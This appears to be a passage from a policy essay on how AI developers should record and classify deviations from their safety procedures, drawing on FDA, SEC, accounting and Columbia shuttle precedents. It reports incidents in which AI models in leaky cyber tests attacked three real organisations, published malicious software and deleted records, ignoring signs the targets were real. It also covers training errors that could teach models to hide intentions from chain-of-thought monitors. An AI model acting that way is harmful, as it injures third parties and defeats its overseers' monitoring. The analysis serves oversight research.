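| METR at Anthropic | METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices | Public, with narrow redactions | Apparently METR's choice |
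| Apollo at OpenAI | Findings on four claims about models | Public, with redactions | Apparently Apollo's choice |

### Does a complete record flood its readers?

The main objection to the fourth view is that nobody can read everything. Phase III drug trials, the large studies that usually come just before a company seeks approval, give an idea of the volume. Researchers at Tufts University found that these trials averaged about 119 deviations each.

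The FDA warns that staff can inflate the count of protocol deviations by including every departure from good clinical practice. Its example is a missing signature on a clinic's delegation log. Someone should fix this, but it is not a deviation, because the protocol probably doesn't mention the signature. A developer that wanted a usable deviation log would likewise include departures from its framework and evaluation plans, but not breaches of ordinary office rules.

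Too many minor reports can also make the serious ones harder to recognise. The SEC created a filing item for material cybersecurity incidents in 2023, and some companies used it to report incidents they had not found to be material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who led the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to report those incidents under a different item, because investors might otherwise confuse them with material ones.

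Embedded evaluators face the same problem on a larger scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. They would have to read internal risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while designing their own evaluations. Krell expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with the process.

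Krell is probably right about six people. But the objection is much weaker against the complete record itself, because recording a deviation and escalating it are separate steps. Gerding asked companies to disclose minor incidents somewhere else, not to stop disclosing them. The FDA's reviewers can start with the short discussion of important deviations and open the full data file when they have a reason to.

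A reviewer can also sample. Suppose a log has 2,000 entries, of which the developer has flagged 40 as important. The reviewer reads those 40 and a random 100 of the other 1,960. If the developer has wrongly classified 2% of the unflagged entries, or about 39, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 87%. If the developer has hidden a single breach among them, the chance is only about 5%. Random sampling is therefore likely to detect habitually careless classification but not a single hidden breach. To find that breach, the reviewer would have to search by subject, for example by reading every entry about elicitation or access to unfiltered models.

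More seriously, a log contains only what staff noticed and wrote down. OpenAI did not know for weeks that its agents had accessed the Medicare portal, so even an honest log would not have included it. The reviewer should therefore also choose some evaluations at random, compare what the testers did with the plan, and look for each discrepancy in the log. If the reviewer finds ten discrepancies and only seven are in the log, about 30% of deviations may be missing, though ten is a small sample.

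### Secrecy

A complete log of a developer's lapses would help anyone trying to steal its models, and it could reveal trade secrets to competitors. Illinois addresses these risks by letting developers require auditors to read everything on the premises and prohibit them from copying documents or taking notes. These limits slow an audit but don't prevent it.

Publication causes more conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators publish. By October 8, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied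 seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

If the developer had a right to approve the report, it would again decide which deviations outsiders hear about, which would defeat the purpose of the fourth view. Redactions are easier to defend, but a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

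Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the whole log from the public, but not from a regulator. Illinois already exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so lawmakers could have given officials the full report without making it public.

Outsiders also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI fired them for the reason it gave, that fear would make its record less complete.

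### Competence and payment

A reviewer with ordinary audit skills can establish whether staff followed a procedure, but judging whether a lapse mattered takes knowledge of AI evaluations, and that science is immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research explains that it is hard to learn much from a test about how a model behaves in other settings. If experts cannot say how much a sound evaluation reveals, they will struggle to judge how much a lapse weakened the results.

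But the developer's staff have the same problem, so the state of the science gives little reason to prefer their judgment. They do know their own systems better, though embedded evaluators could partly acquire that advantage. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that broader outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. They reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them, which it has since begun to do.

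The hardest problem is that the developer usually pays the auditor. Illinois prohibits the two from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit provisions do not stop it from choosing a more lenient one the next year. AB 1405 prohibits individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers removed that rule.

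Voluntary arrangements can involve closer ties. Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. An evaluator with a large partnership to protect has a reason to call a borderline deviation minor, even if nobody asks it to.

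Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves. This removes the direct dependence but limits the work to what donors will support. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. The state could collect the fees and appoint the auditors. Illinois will charge large developers a share of its agency's administrative costs, so it could add the cost of audits to that charge.

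## Can importance be judged when no harm has followed?

Under the third view, a regulator hears about a deviation only once it has caused harm or created a clear danger. The other views let someone classify a deviation by what it could have caused. A defender of the third view can object that almost any lapse could have led to disaster, so these classifications are guesses that nobody can check.

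### Two tests for a harmless deviation

The expected-harm test multiplies the probability of harm that a deviation added by the size of that harm. This quantifies the balance of probability and magnitude in *Basic v. Levinson*. The decision test estimates the probability that following the correct procedure would have changed a decision to release a model or strengthen its safeguards.

This example uses an imaginary developer and invented numbers. The developer requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least 50% of a set of biology tasks, and it deviates from its testing procedures in two cases. In the first case, the test of a model already in use finishes three days late. Before the result arrives, staff think there is a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. In the second case, testers leave out the planned elicitation techniques and the model scores 45%. The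 developer keeps it in use with the weaker safeguards until the next test, six months later.

Suppose a model above the threshold with weak safeguards has a one in 1,000 chance per year of contributing to a disaster that costs $200 billion. The expected harm is then $200 million a year. The late test adds 2% of three days' expected harm, or about $33,000. The missing elicitation adds at most $100 million times the chance that the model would have reached 50% in a proper test.

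That chance depends on how much elicitation improves the score, and the gain has to be at least five points. In the table, the gain is assumed to be normally distributed, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Deviation | Chance that the correct procedure changes the decision | Expected harm if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 | Expected harm if it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test finishes 3 days late | About 0 | $33,000 | $330 |
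| No elicitation, expected gain of 2 points (2) | 7% | $7 million | $70,000 |
| No elicitation, expected gain of 4 points (4) | 40% | $40 million | $400,000 |
| No elicitation, expected gain of 8 points (4) | 77% | $77 million | $770,000 |

Running the test late scores about zero on the decision test because it gives the same result as running it on time. At worst, the company strengthens its safeguards three days late.

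Suppose the developer escalates any deviation with an expected harm above $1 million. The missing elicitation is then a breach in every row if the yearly risk is one in 1,000, and in no row if it is one in 100,000. Nobody currently knows which figure is closer to the true risk. If the developer instead escalates any deviation with more than a 10% chance of a changed decision, the missing elicitation is minor with an expected gain of two points from elicitation and a breach with a gain of four.

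The expected-harm test is more useful for ranking deviations than for setting a materiality threshold. Even with the smallest gain in the table, leaving out elicitation is about 200 times worse than finishing late. This ratio doesn't depend on the cost or yearly risk of the disaster, because they affect both cases equally.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report treats risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that the company's safeguards fail to prevent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts this as true by definition but says he doesn't know how to calculate the total or use it.

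Experts can make the estimate the decision test needs by running comparable models with and without the missing technique and measuring the difference. If the model had scored 20% instead of 45%, none of the gains in the table would plausibly have raised its score to 50%, so the same lapse would have been minor. But some techniques, such as best-of-N, can add far more, so a developer should measure the gain on its own tasks before assuming it is only a few points.

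If a developer would have released the model whatever the evaluations showed, no lapse could have changed the decision, so the decision test perversely makes every lapse look minor. The developer should therefore ask what a reasonable external researcher would have decided. The decision test also does not cover lapses that cause harm directly, for example by letting a model out of its test environment. For those, someone has to estimate the harm, even if only roughly.

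### The open connection in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by asking them to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built some of the environments for these tests. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither company knew the connection was open until late July.

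So nobody had classified the fault before it caused harm. Anthropic writes that a test range with only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real, which suggests how people might have classified the fault. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that normally prevent misuse, which Anthropic says is safe only if the test is properly contained.

The models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six test runs. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one company's application.

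Anthropic began reviewing its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations were unaware of the activity until Anthropic contacted them. This weakens the argument that harm leaves evidence outside the developer. The earliest break-in known at the time was in April, so a duty to report harm would have produced no report for about three months.

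Rep. Casar's office argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. thezvi makes a similar point about the August Risk Report, which relies partly on monitoring to reveal a badly misaligned model. He asks whether the company can be sure it would notice such a model if it did not notice the open connection.

Suppose an engineer had found the connection before any break-in. Under the decision test, the engineer would probably have classed it as minor, since sealing the environment might not have changed any decision about releasing a model. Applying the expected-harm test would have required the chance of a break-in per run. Anthropic found six in the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent and this was the true rate, the engineer would have had a 96% chance of finding no break-in in 1,000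 runs, and might well have concluded that the connection was harmless. But at the same rate, six break-ins would be expected in 141,006 runs. Some of the runs may have had no open connection, in which case the rate for connected runs was higher.

Even after harm had occurred, it was unclear how serious the fault was. On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to act as intended. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

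In its later assessment, Anthropic calls the incidents "serious" and says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models said. It now thinks the models disregarded evidence that their targets were real and pursued their task recklessly. It also reports that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked. A reviewer who waited for harm would still have had to interpret it, and Anthropic's first interpretation was too favourable.

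### Graders that saw the models' reasoning

Developers also made a training error in 2026 that may never harm anyone. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. During reinforcement learning, a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. Developers try to hide the reasoning from the grader, because a model that lost points for writing that it planned to cheat might stop writing about its plans but keep cheating.

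Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8% of training episodes. The error affected computer-use tasks, office work and a few science environments, as well as two earlier models. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed the model's reasoning.

Anthropic did not believe that its process errors, including this one, posed significant safety risks for a model at this capability level. But it said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

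In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, outside reviewers at Redwood Research were more concerned about Anthropic's processes than about the immediate danger. They considered that danger small, partly because Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on being able to read the model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. However, the training error was at least the second independent one of its kind at Anthropic. An earlier one had affected less than 0.01% of samples.

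Redwood Research estimates that staff could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that checking 100 random samples of what the grader received would probably have been enough. A check of that size has a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected sample if the error is in 8% of samples, but only a 1% chance if it is in 0.01%. The smaller error was much harder to find, so missing it is weaker evidence that Anthropic was careless.

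Both tests above would probably have classified the 8% error as minor, since there is little sign that it changed a release decision or made a disaster much more likely. Auditors who grade a control by what it could let through would be stricter. The same gap in checking could expose the reasoning of a more dangerous model, whose developer might depend on that reasoning to detect sabotage. That risk is a good reason to tell the board even if the affected model is harmless.

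The problem also affected an estimated 2.7% or more of training episodes for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a summary of the August Risk Report on the news feed of Webull, a broker. Some of that training may have happened before Anthropic discovered the earlier error. The company now aims to keep the rate below 0.1%. To have a 95% chance of catching an error at that rate, its staff would need to check about 3,000 random samples.

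OpenAI found the same kind of error when it scanned past training runs with a detection system it had built. It concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have substantially affected how well people could monitor its models. It found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and that a general measure of how well the models' reasoning reveals their behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and the measure did not change, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's conclusion.

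This evidence removed about 80% of the concern the review's writer would otherwise have had about releasing the models. The remaining worry is that the grader had an effect too narrow for the general measure to detect. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of those attempts, and the grader punished it each time, that would be only 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic slip). The model could still learn to stop mentioning the desire while its reasoning on everything else stayed the same. The writer puts the chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress such warning signs at perhaps 3%.

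For these models, 3% may be small, but waiting for harm would be a particularly poor way to find out. A model that has learned not to reveal a bad intention writes the same reasoning as a model that never had one, so the absence of warning signs is weak evidence that the error was harmless.

### The foam strikes on Columbia

NASA's experience with the space shuttle shows how an organisation can mistake a run of harmless deviations for proof of safety. Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the orbiter, which carried the crew, but foam came off anyway. In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable images.

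As shuttles kept landing safely, managers came to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem to fix between flights. They called it "in-family", NASA's term for a problem that engineers had seen, analysed and understood before. But engineers had not established what a large piece of foam would do to the front edge of a wing.

In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off a space shuttle's external tank and struck a booster rocket. It came from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the struts that held the orbiter's nose. Managers ordered a study of the cause but did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly, a more serious category that called for a resolution before the next launch. The study was unfinished when Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. About 82 seconds later, foam from the left bipod ramp of Columbia's tank hit the orbiter's left wing. Columbia broke apart during its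 return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

The Board counted six earlier flights on which foam had come off that ramp. If each loss of foam had a 10% chance of destroying the shuttle, all six flights would still have landed safely 53% of the time. Even if the chance had been 39%, all six would have landed safely 5% of the time. The earlier flights therefore showed little more than that disaster was not nearly certain.

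If a procedure is repeated *n* times without harm, we can rule out only a risk above roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters are a more recent example. According to Webull, the company found no evidence of misuse but acknowledged concern that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. Even if Anthropic would have detected any misuse, its finding rules out only a rate above about three in the roughly 50,000 people with access, and one person misusing the model could be enough to cause serious harm.

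### Does hindsight make the foam look obvious?

A defender of NASA's managers could reply that the foam stands out only because it killed people. The shuttle was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for components whose failure could destroy it, and most of those components never caused an accident. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some participants how it had supposedly ended, giving different groups different endings. These participants judged the ending they were given to be more likely than did participants who were told no ending.

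The same bias would affect anyone who reviewed an AI developer's log after a disaster. If one of 500 deviations had contributed, it would look obviously serious in hindsight. But perhaps 99 others had looked just as serious beforehand, and a developer that stopped work for all 100 would have stopped unnecessarily 99 times. A fair reviewer should count those false alarms too.

However, hindsight mainly distorts judgments of how likely the disaster was, and matters less if the reviewer asks what reason people had for thinking the anomaly safe. In December 2002, before Columbia was lost, someone could have asked whether any test had shown that the wing's edge would survive a large piece of foam, and found that none had. In July 2003 investigators fired a similar piece at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across, an experiment NASA could have done years earlier.

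An AI developer has a good reason to call a deviation minor if it can explain why harm was unlikely, for example because the model scored far below the threshold in a sound test. Earlier lapses of the same kind that had no consequences are a poor reason on their own. Anthropic defended its four shortfalls by explaining why harm was unlikely, although its explanation relied partly on the tests in doubt.

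### Re-running the correct procedure

Experiments could show whether people can recognise a minor deviation before harm follows. A developer would draw a random sample of evaluation deviations it had called minor and repeat each evaluation as the plan required. It would then count how often the new result would have changed a release or safeguard decision. If none of 50 re-runs would have changed a decision, the developer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 6%. To show that the rate was below 1%, it would need about 300 re-runs, again with no changed decisions.

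The sample should also include deviations that the developer called important, and the staff doing the re-runs should not know which ones they are. If the deviations labelled important changed decisions much more often than the others, people could evidently judge importance without waiting for harm. If both groups changed decisions equally often, the labels would be useless and the third view would be considerably more plausible.

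Anthropic's investigation of its break-ins shows that re-running a model can reveal a lapse to be more serious than its original outcome suggested. In July the company was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model had stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When staff restarted the model from different points in the record, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now says that the original result may have been lucky.

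A re-run can also help estimate the risk from a containment failure, as long as the new environment is sealed. In Anthropic's simulated version of the misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because the models' outputs correctly identified the environment as a simulation. But even if 30% is ten times too high, a 3% chance that a model attacks a stranger's systems is a good reason to escalate an open connection on the day someone finds it.

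Re-running is harder for errors in training, because a full training run can cost far more than an evaluation. A sample limited to cheap re-runs could leave out the most serious deviations. Developers can use smaller experiments instead, provided they measure the right effect. OpenAI ran several that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. Most used more affected samples than its released models had. Redwood Research finds these experiments compelling for the properties they measured, but would like OpenAI to run versions that check whether a model stops mentioning rare bad intentions.

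## Do organisations classify their own errors fairly?

A developer's staff usually know more about a deviation than anyone else, which is why supporters of the first view trust them to classify it. Supporters of the fourth view distrust them because they also have more to lose if someone calls the deviation a breach. The best evidence on this disagreement comes from public companies, which also classify their own errors but have to publish many of the corrections. Researchers can therefore compare the label managers chose with the size of the error and what later happened to the company.

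### How managers defend a label

A US company that finds an error in its past accounts can correct it in several ways, depending on how important its managers say the error is.

| Correction | When the company may use it | What investors see |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement ("Big R") | The error is material to past accounts | A separate notice warning them not to rely on those accounts |
| Revision ("little r") | The error is immaterial to past accounts, but correcting it all at once would distort the current ones | Changed figures for past years and a footnote |
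| Catch-up adjustment | The error is immaterial to past and current accounts | A one-off correction in the current accounts |

Managers have good reasons to avoid labelling a correction a restatement. Thompson's (2017) dissertation, *Revisions Versus Restatements*, lists the consequences that earlier researchers had linked to restatements, including falling share prices, lawsuits and executives losing their jobs.

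SEC staff sometimes ask a company why it considered an error immaterial, and the correspondence later becomes public. *The Materiality of Accounting Errors* (Acito, Burks and Johnson, 2019) used these letters to study managers' reasoning. The study began with 2,748 errors that companies disclosed between 2009 and 2015 and corrected as immaterial. The SEC asked for an explanation in 116 cases and kept eight of the replies confidential, leaving 108 to study.

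Most of the eight largest audit firms suggest a threshold of 5% of pre-tax income in their manuals. The errors that managers explained were often far larger. In half of the 76 explanations that compared the error with earnings, managers reported an error of at least 23.7% in some quarter or year, and in three-quarters they reported one of at least 7.9%.

Some of these percentages are large because earnings were unusually low. Suppose a company that normally earns $100 million a year earns only $2 million in a bad year. An error of $400,000 is 20% of that year's earnings, but it would be 0.4% in a normal year, and investors would hardly care about it. Acito and colleagues found that unusually low or near-zero earnings explained about half of the periods in which an error exceeded 5%, but they found the other half harder to explain.

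For 69 periods, managers argued that a benchmark, usually earnings, was abnormally low. The researchers checked each claim against the company's average for the previous three years. In 12 periods (17%), the benchmark was at least as high as that average, even after the researchers excluded companies that were close to breaking even. When they compared it with the periods just before and after instead, 18 claims (26%) looked suspect. The SEC did not challenge any of the 69 claims.

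The researchers found no sign that managers hid the worst periods. Errors exceeded 5% of earnings in about half of the periods that managers included in their explanations and about half of those they left out. Managers mostly disclosed the facts but sometimes interpreted them too generously. If AI developers behave similarly, an outsider with a complete record will still have to check the developer's reasons for each classification.

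SEC staff had listed nine circumstances that can make a small error material. Of the 41 companies that discussed some but not all of them, 33 left out whether the company could measure the item precisely. The omission is telling because this factor often counts against the company, though the companies may have thought it unimportant.

### A regulator that rarely objects

The SEC challenged only 17 of the 108 explanations, asking for more detail in ten cases and disagreeing in seven. Only one of those seven disputes led the company to issue the warning that accompanies a restatement. The SEC asked for the same warning from a company that had misclassified cash equal to 93% of its reported balance, but the company called its correction a revision, and the SEC took no further action.

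This deference could mean that the managers were usually right. Acito also suggests in Virginia Tech's *Andrew Acito Quoted in Wall Street Journal* that the SEC may fear that frequent challenges would make managers too cautious and lead to unnecessary restatements.

The SEC seems to have been more likely to challenge companies that were candid. About 53% of the explanations it challenged admitted that at least one of the SEC's nine circumstances applied, compared with 13% of the others. This finding is tentative because there were only 17 challenges. The SEC may have been right to focus on these cases, but a company that learned of the pattern would have a reason to admit less.

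SEC staff asked about only 4.2% of the corrections and tended to choose larger and more complicated errors, so the 108 cases are not typical of all immaterial errors. Managers may also have improved their reasoning after the SEC asked for it. The results show how companies defend difficult classifications, but not how often companies misclassify errors in general.

A comparison across the larger database avoids this selection. Acito and colleagues excluded years with unusually low earnings and found errors above 5% of earnings in 12.2% of the past years that companies revised, but in only 1.9% of cases where companies corrected the current year instead. A partner at a large audit firm confirmed that auditors were more lenient about past years and said that the SEC wanted fewer formal restatements.

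An AI developer might be similarly lenient about a faulty evaluation once it has released the model. By then the developer has already made the release decision, but people may still be using the model, so the fault could matter more than it did before.

### Whether managers' pay affects the label

If managers label errors based only on what they know about them, their own pay should make no difference. Thompson (2023) tested this in *Reporting misstatements as revisions* using clawbacks, which let a company recover pay from its executives after a restatement. She classed a revision as suspect if it met at least one common criterion for a material error, and 29% of revisions did. Suspect revisions were 15% to 29% more likely when managers faced a clawback for reporting a restatement.

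The pattern was especially clear when the company could recover pay without proving misconduct, and when the correction substantially reduced past profits. In these cases, managers could lose money even if they had done nothing wrong.

The estimates changed a great deal between versions of the research. The share of suspect revisions was almost 40% in Thompson's dissertation and 45% in her summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (2019). According to that summary, companies with clawbacks labelled 70.1% of their material misstatements as revisions, compared with 26.8% at other companies. The published estimates suggest a smaller effect and are safer to use, but the changes show how much the result depends on the method and on what counts as suspect.

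Earlier research had found no evidence of concealment. In the dissertation, Thompson argues that Tan and Young (2015) missed it because they pooled all revisions, most of which correct immaterial errors. She looked at errors that were small in percentage terms but material for another reason, such as helping the company meet a forecast. Managers have the most discretion over these errors, and they became more likely to call them immaterial after a 2008 SEC report encouraged more discretion.

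The managers may have known something reassuring about these errors that the researcher could not see. Thompson argues that this would not explain why the pattern was stronger when managers had more to gain from the milder label. Her argument is persuasive but not conclusive, since companies with clawbacks may differ from others in ways that also affect the errors they make.

Investors' reactions give her argument some support. In the 2019 summary, share prices fell more in the month of a suspect revision than in the month of an ordinary one. But the difference was not significant over the three days around the announcement, and other news can affect a share price over a month.

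Thompson also found in her dissertation that auditors with expertise in the client's industry limited the opportunistic use of revisions, while the Big Four audit firms as a group did not. If this applies to AI, developers should choose reviewers for their understanding of model evaluations rather than their firm's reputation.

Mondaq reports that the SEC acknowledged concerns, dating back to 2015, that companies might be misjudging materiality to avoid clawbacks. The clawback rule it adopted in October 2022 covers revisions as well as restatements, which removes much of the incentive to classify an error as a revision. Comparing the same companies before and after the rule took effect would be a stronger test than comparing companies with and without clawbacks.

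In *Assessing Materiality*, Paul Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, wrote that an assessment "would not be objective" if a company, auditor or audit committee had slanted it to avoid a restatement. His staff often heard companies argue that a large error was immaterial because of the circumstances, although the SEC's 1999 guidance had mentioned circumstances to explain why a small error could be material. Munter thought this argument became harder to make as the error grew. He was describing his office's experience, so his statement does not show how common biased assessments are.

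### Weaknesses that companies reported too late

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers to report material weaknesses in their companies' financial controls. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts and could be identified as having had weak controls when the errors occurred. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness in that period. The others and their auditors had reported that the controls were effective.

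The American Accounting Association describes a related study by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu of 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Before restating, 134 had reported a material weakness in their controls. Of the other 525, 314 admitted when they restated that their controls had been weak. So of the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at some point, 134 (30%) reported one before restating. The two studies cover similar companies, so neither independently confirms the other.

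A company can report a weakness late without being dishonest. Rice and Weber found that companies were more likely to report weaknesses when their auditors put in more effort, which suggests that some of the companies that didn't report had not found the problem. But companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report, as were those that paid their auditors more for other services. These results fit the suspicion that interests also played a part.

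Hindsight may also make these weaknesses look more obvious than they were. These studies leave out companies with weak controls but no restatement, and Rice and Weber warn that their findings may not apply to such companies.

Honest reporting may even have backfired. According to the study with Wu, quoted in Global Compliance News (2015), this is because managers who disclose a weakness cannot plausibly claim later that they were unaware of it. SB 53 may likewise discourage AI developers from disclosing their own violations.

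Even independent staff may judge some faults too gently. *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018) describes an experiment in which internal auditors were less likely to conclude that there was a material weakness when the problem was the "tone at the top" (the example set by senior managers) than when it was in a specific process, even though a poor example at the top can affect every process in a company. The auditors may have been reluctant to criticise their superiors, or they may have found a vague fault harder to grade.

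External auditors have a different incentive to be lenient. According to *Don't make me look bad* (2019), audit offices that reported more material weaknesses had lower growth in clients and fees. The researchers looked at clients that had received clean opinions themselves, to isolate the effect on an office's reputation. If AI developers also avoid strict reviewers, moving classification outside the company will only partly remove the bias.

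### Small errors as early warnings

An organisation can judge an error's size correctly but misjudge what the error reveals. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper studied errors that companies had called immaterial. The University of Arizona (2021) reports that these errors predicted further errors, material weaknesses and letters from the SEC. Choudhary says they are an "equal or better indicator" of potential problems than the material errors that companies correct through restatements.

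In *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (Ho, 2024), former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest gives the example of an employee who embezzles $50,000 from a company with $500 billion in assets. The sum is trivial, but Grundfest asks what else the employee could have stolen under the same controls. When a training error is harmless, an AI developer should similarly ask what other errors the same controls could have missed.

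At the same meeting, Choudhary presented figures from 2,500 audits of public companies between 2004 and 2015. Auditors found no errors in 18% of the audits. Managers corrected every error in only 10%, and they corrected none in 41%, or about half of the audits in which errors were found.

Many of these errors must have been small, so this was probably less serious than it sounds. In less than 1% of the audits, managers left errors uncorrected that exceeded the auditor's materiality level. About 12% of these cases later led to a restatement. Choudhary said she did not know whether these managers had misapplied the guidance or exploited it, because the study had not examined the circumstances. Her figures suggest that managers rarely leave an error uncorrected once an auditor has measured it as material. Small errors and disputed circumstances are the greater danger, because they give managers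 more room to argue.

### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

Accounting researchers can check how a company classified an error against restatements, share prices and SEC letters. AI developers publish nothing equivalent, so the lack of proven misclassification is only weak evidence that they classify their deviations fairly.

Some differences suggest that AI developers would be more biased than public companies. An accountant who calls a 24% error immaterial has to justify dismissing that figure, whereas safety staff have no accepted scale for measuring deviations. Public companies also have auditors and a regulator, and the bias in Thompson's study appeared despite both. A developer may have a multibillion-dollar launch at stake, which could influence its staff more than the prospect of losing a bonus.

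Other differences favour the developers. Many of their safety staff chose the job because they worry about AI, and some would resign over a serious violation. Developers have also sometimes corrected themselves in public. Anthropic, for example, first played down its models' break-ins at three organisations and later called them serious. But that correction followed an unusually public incident, so it is weak evidence of how staff label a lapse that only their own team knows about.

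Accounting percentages such as Thompson's 29% should therefore not be used to estimate the share of an AI developer's "minor" deviations that are breaches. It is more reasonable to expect the same pattern, in which staff classify clear cases fairly but favour the milder label when the standard is vague and they have something to lose.

### Measuring fairness directly

Before asking whether a developer is biased, researchers would need to know how often impartial experts agree. They could give two experts the same deviations and background information, without the developer's labels. Clinical trials would be a good place to try this, because the data file that the FDA requests already records every deviation and the sponsor's flag. An FDA reviewer could classify a sample without seeing the flags, then compare the results with them.

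A high agreement rate can be misleading when most deviations are minor. Suppose two experts each call 100 of 1,000 deviations important and agree on 850, a rate of 85%. They would agree on about 820 if each chose 100 at random. Of the 100 deviations that one expert calls important, the other agrees on only 25. If AI experts did no better than this, a disagreement between an expert and a developer would be poor evidence that the developer was biased.

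A more direct test would compare how a developer labels deviations when it has a lot at stake and when it has little. Researchers could take deviations discovered in the month before a launch and similar ones from quieter times, and ask experts who do not know the dates to confirm that both groups are equally serious. If staff called 10% of deviations important in quiet periods but only 4% before launches, the developer's interest in launching would most likely explain the difference. The researchers would need about 280 deviations in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably.

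Few developers are likely to log that many evaluation deviations in a year, so several would have to pool their records. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could help if auditors record how the developer had classified each deviation before the auditors reached their own conclusion.

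## How a classification can be gamed, and what limits it

A developer that prefers the milder label can also avoid having to consider the stricter one, for example by postponing the decision or changing the rule first. Most of the loopholes described here are in Anthropic's texts, largely because Anthropic has published more about its compliance rules than other developers have. These loopholes show that the rules could be gamed, but there is no proof that Anthropic gamed them in any of these cases.

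### Delaying the judgment

If a deadline starts only when a company reaches a conclusion, the company can postpone the deadline by delaying the conclusion. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to publish a discussion of an internal model's risks within 30 days of "determining" that the model was in scope, meaning that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of the company's public models. The policy set no deadline for making that determination.

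Under another rule, when Anthropic publicly deployed a model it judged significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report, it had to publish the same kind of discussion, but the 30-day period did not apply. The policy did not define public deployment.

Both rules became controversial in April 2026 because of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Version 3.0 takes effect, and Anthropic's staff get access to an early version of Mythos |
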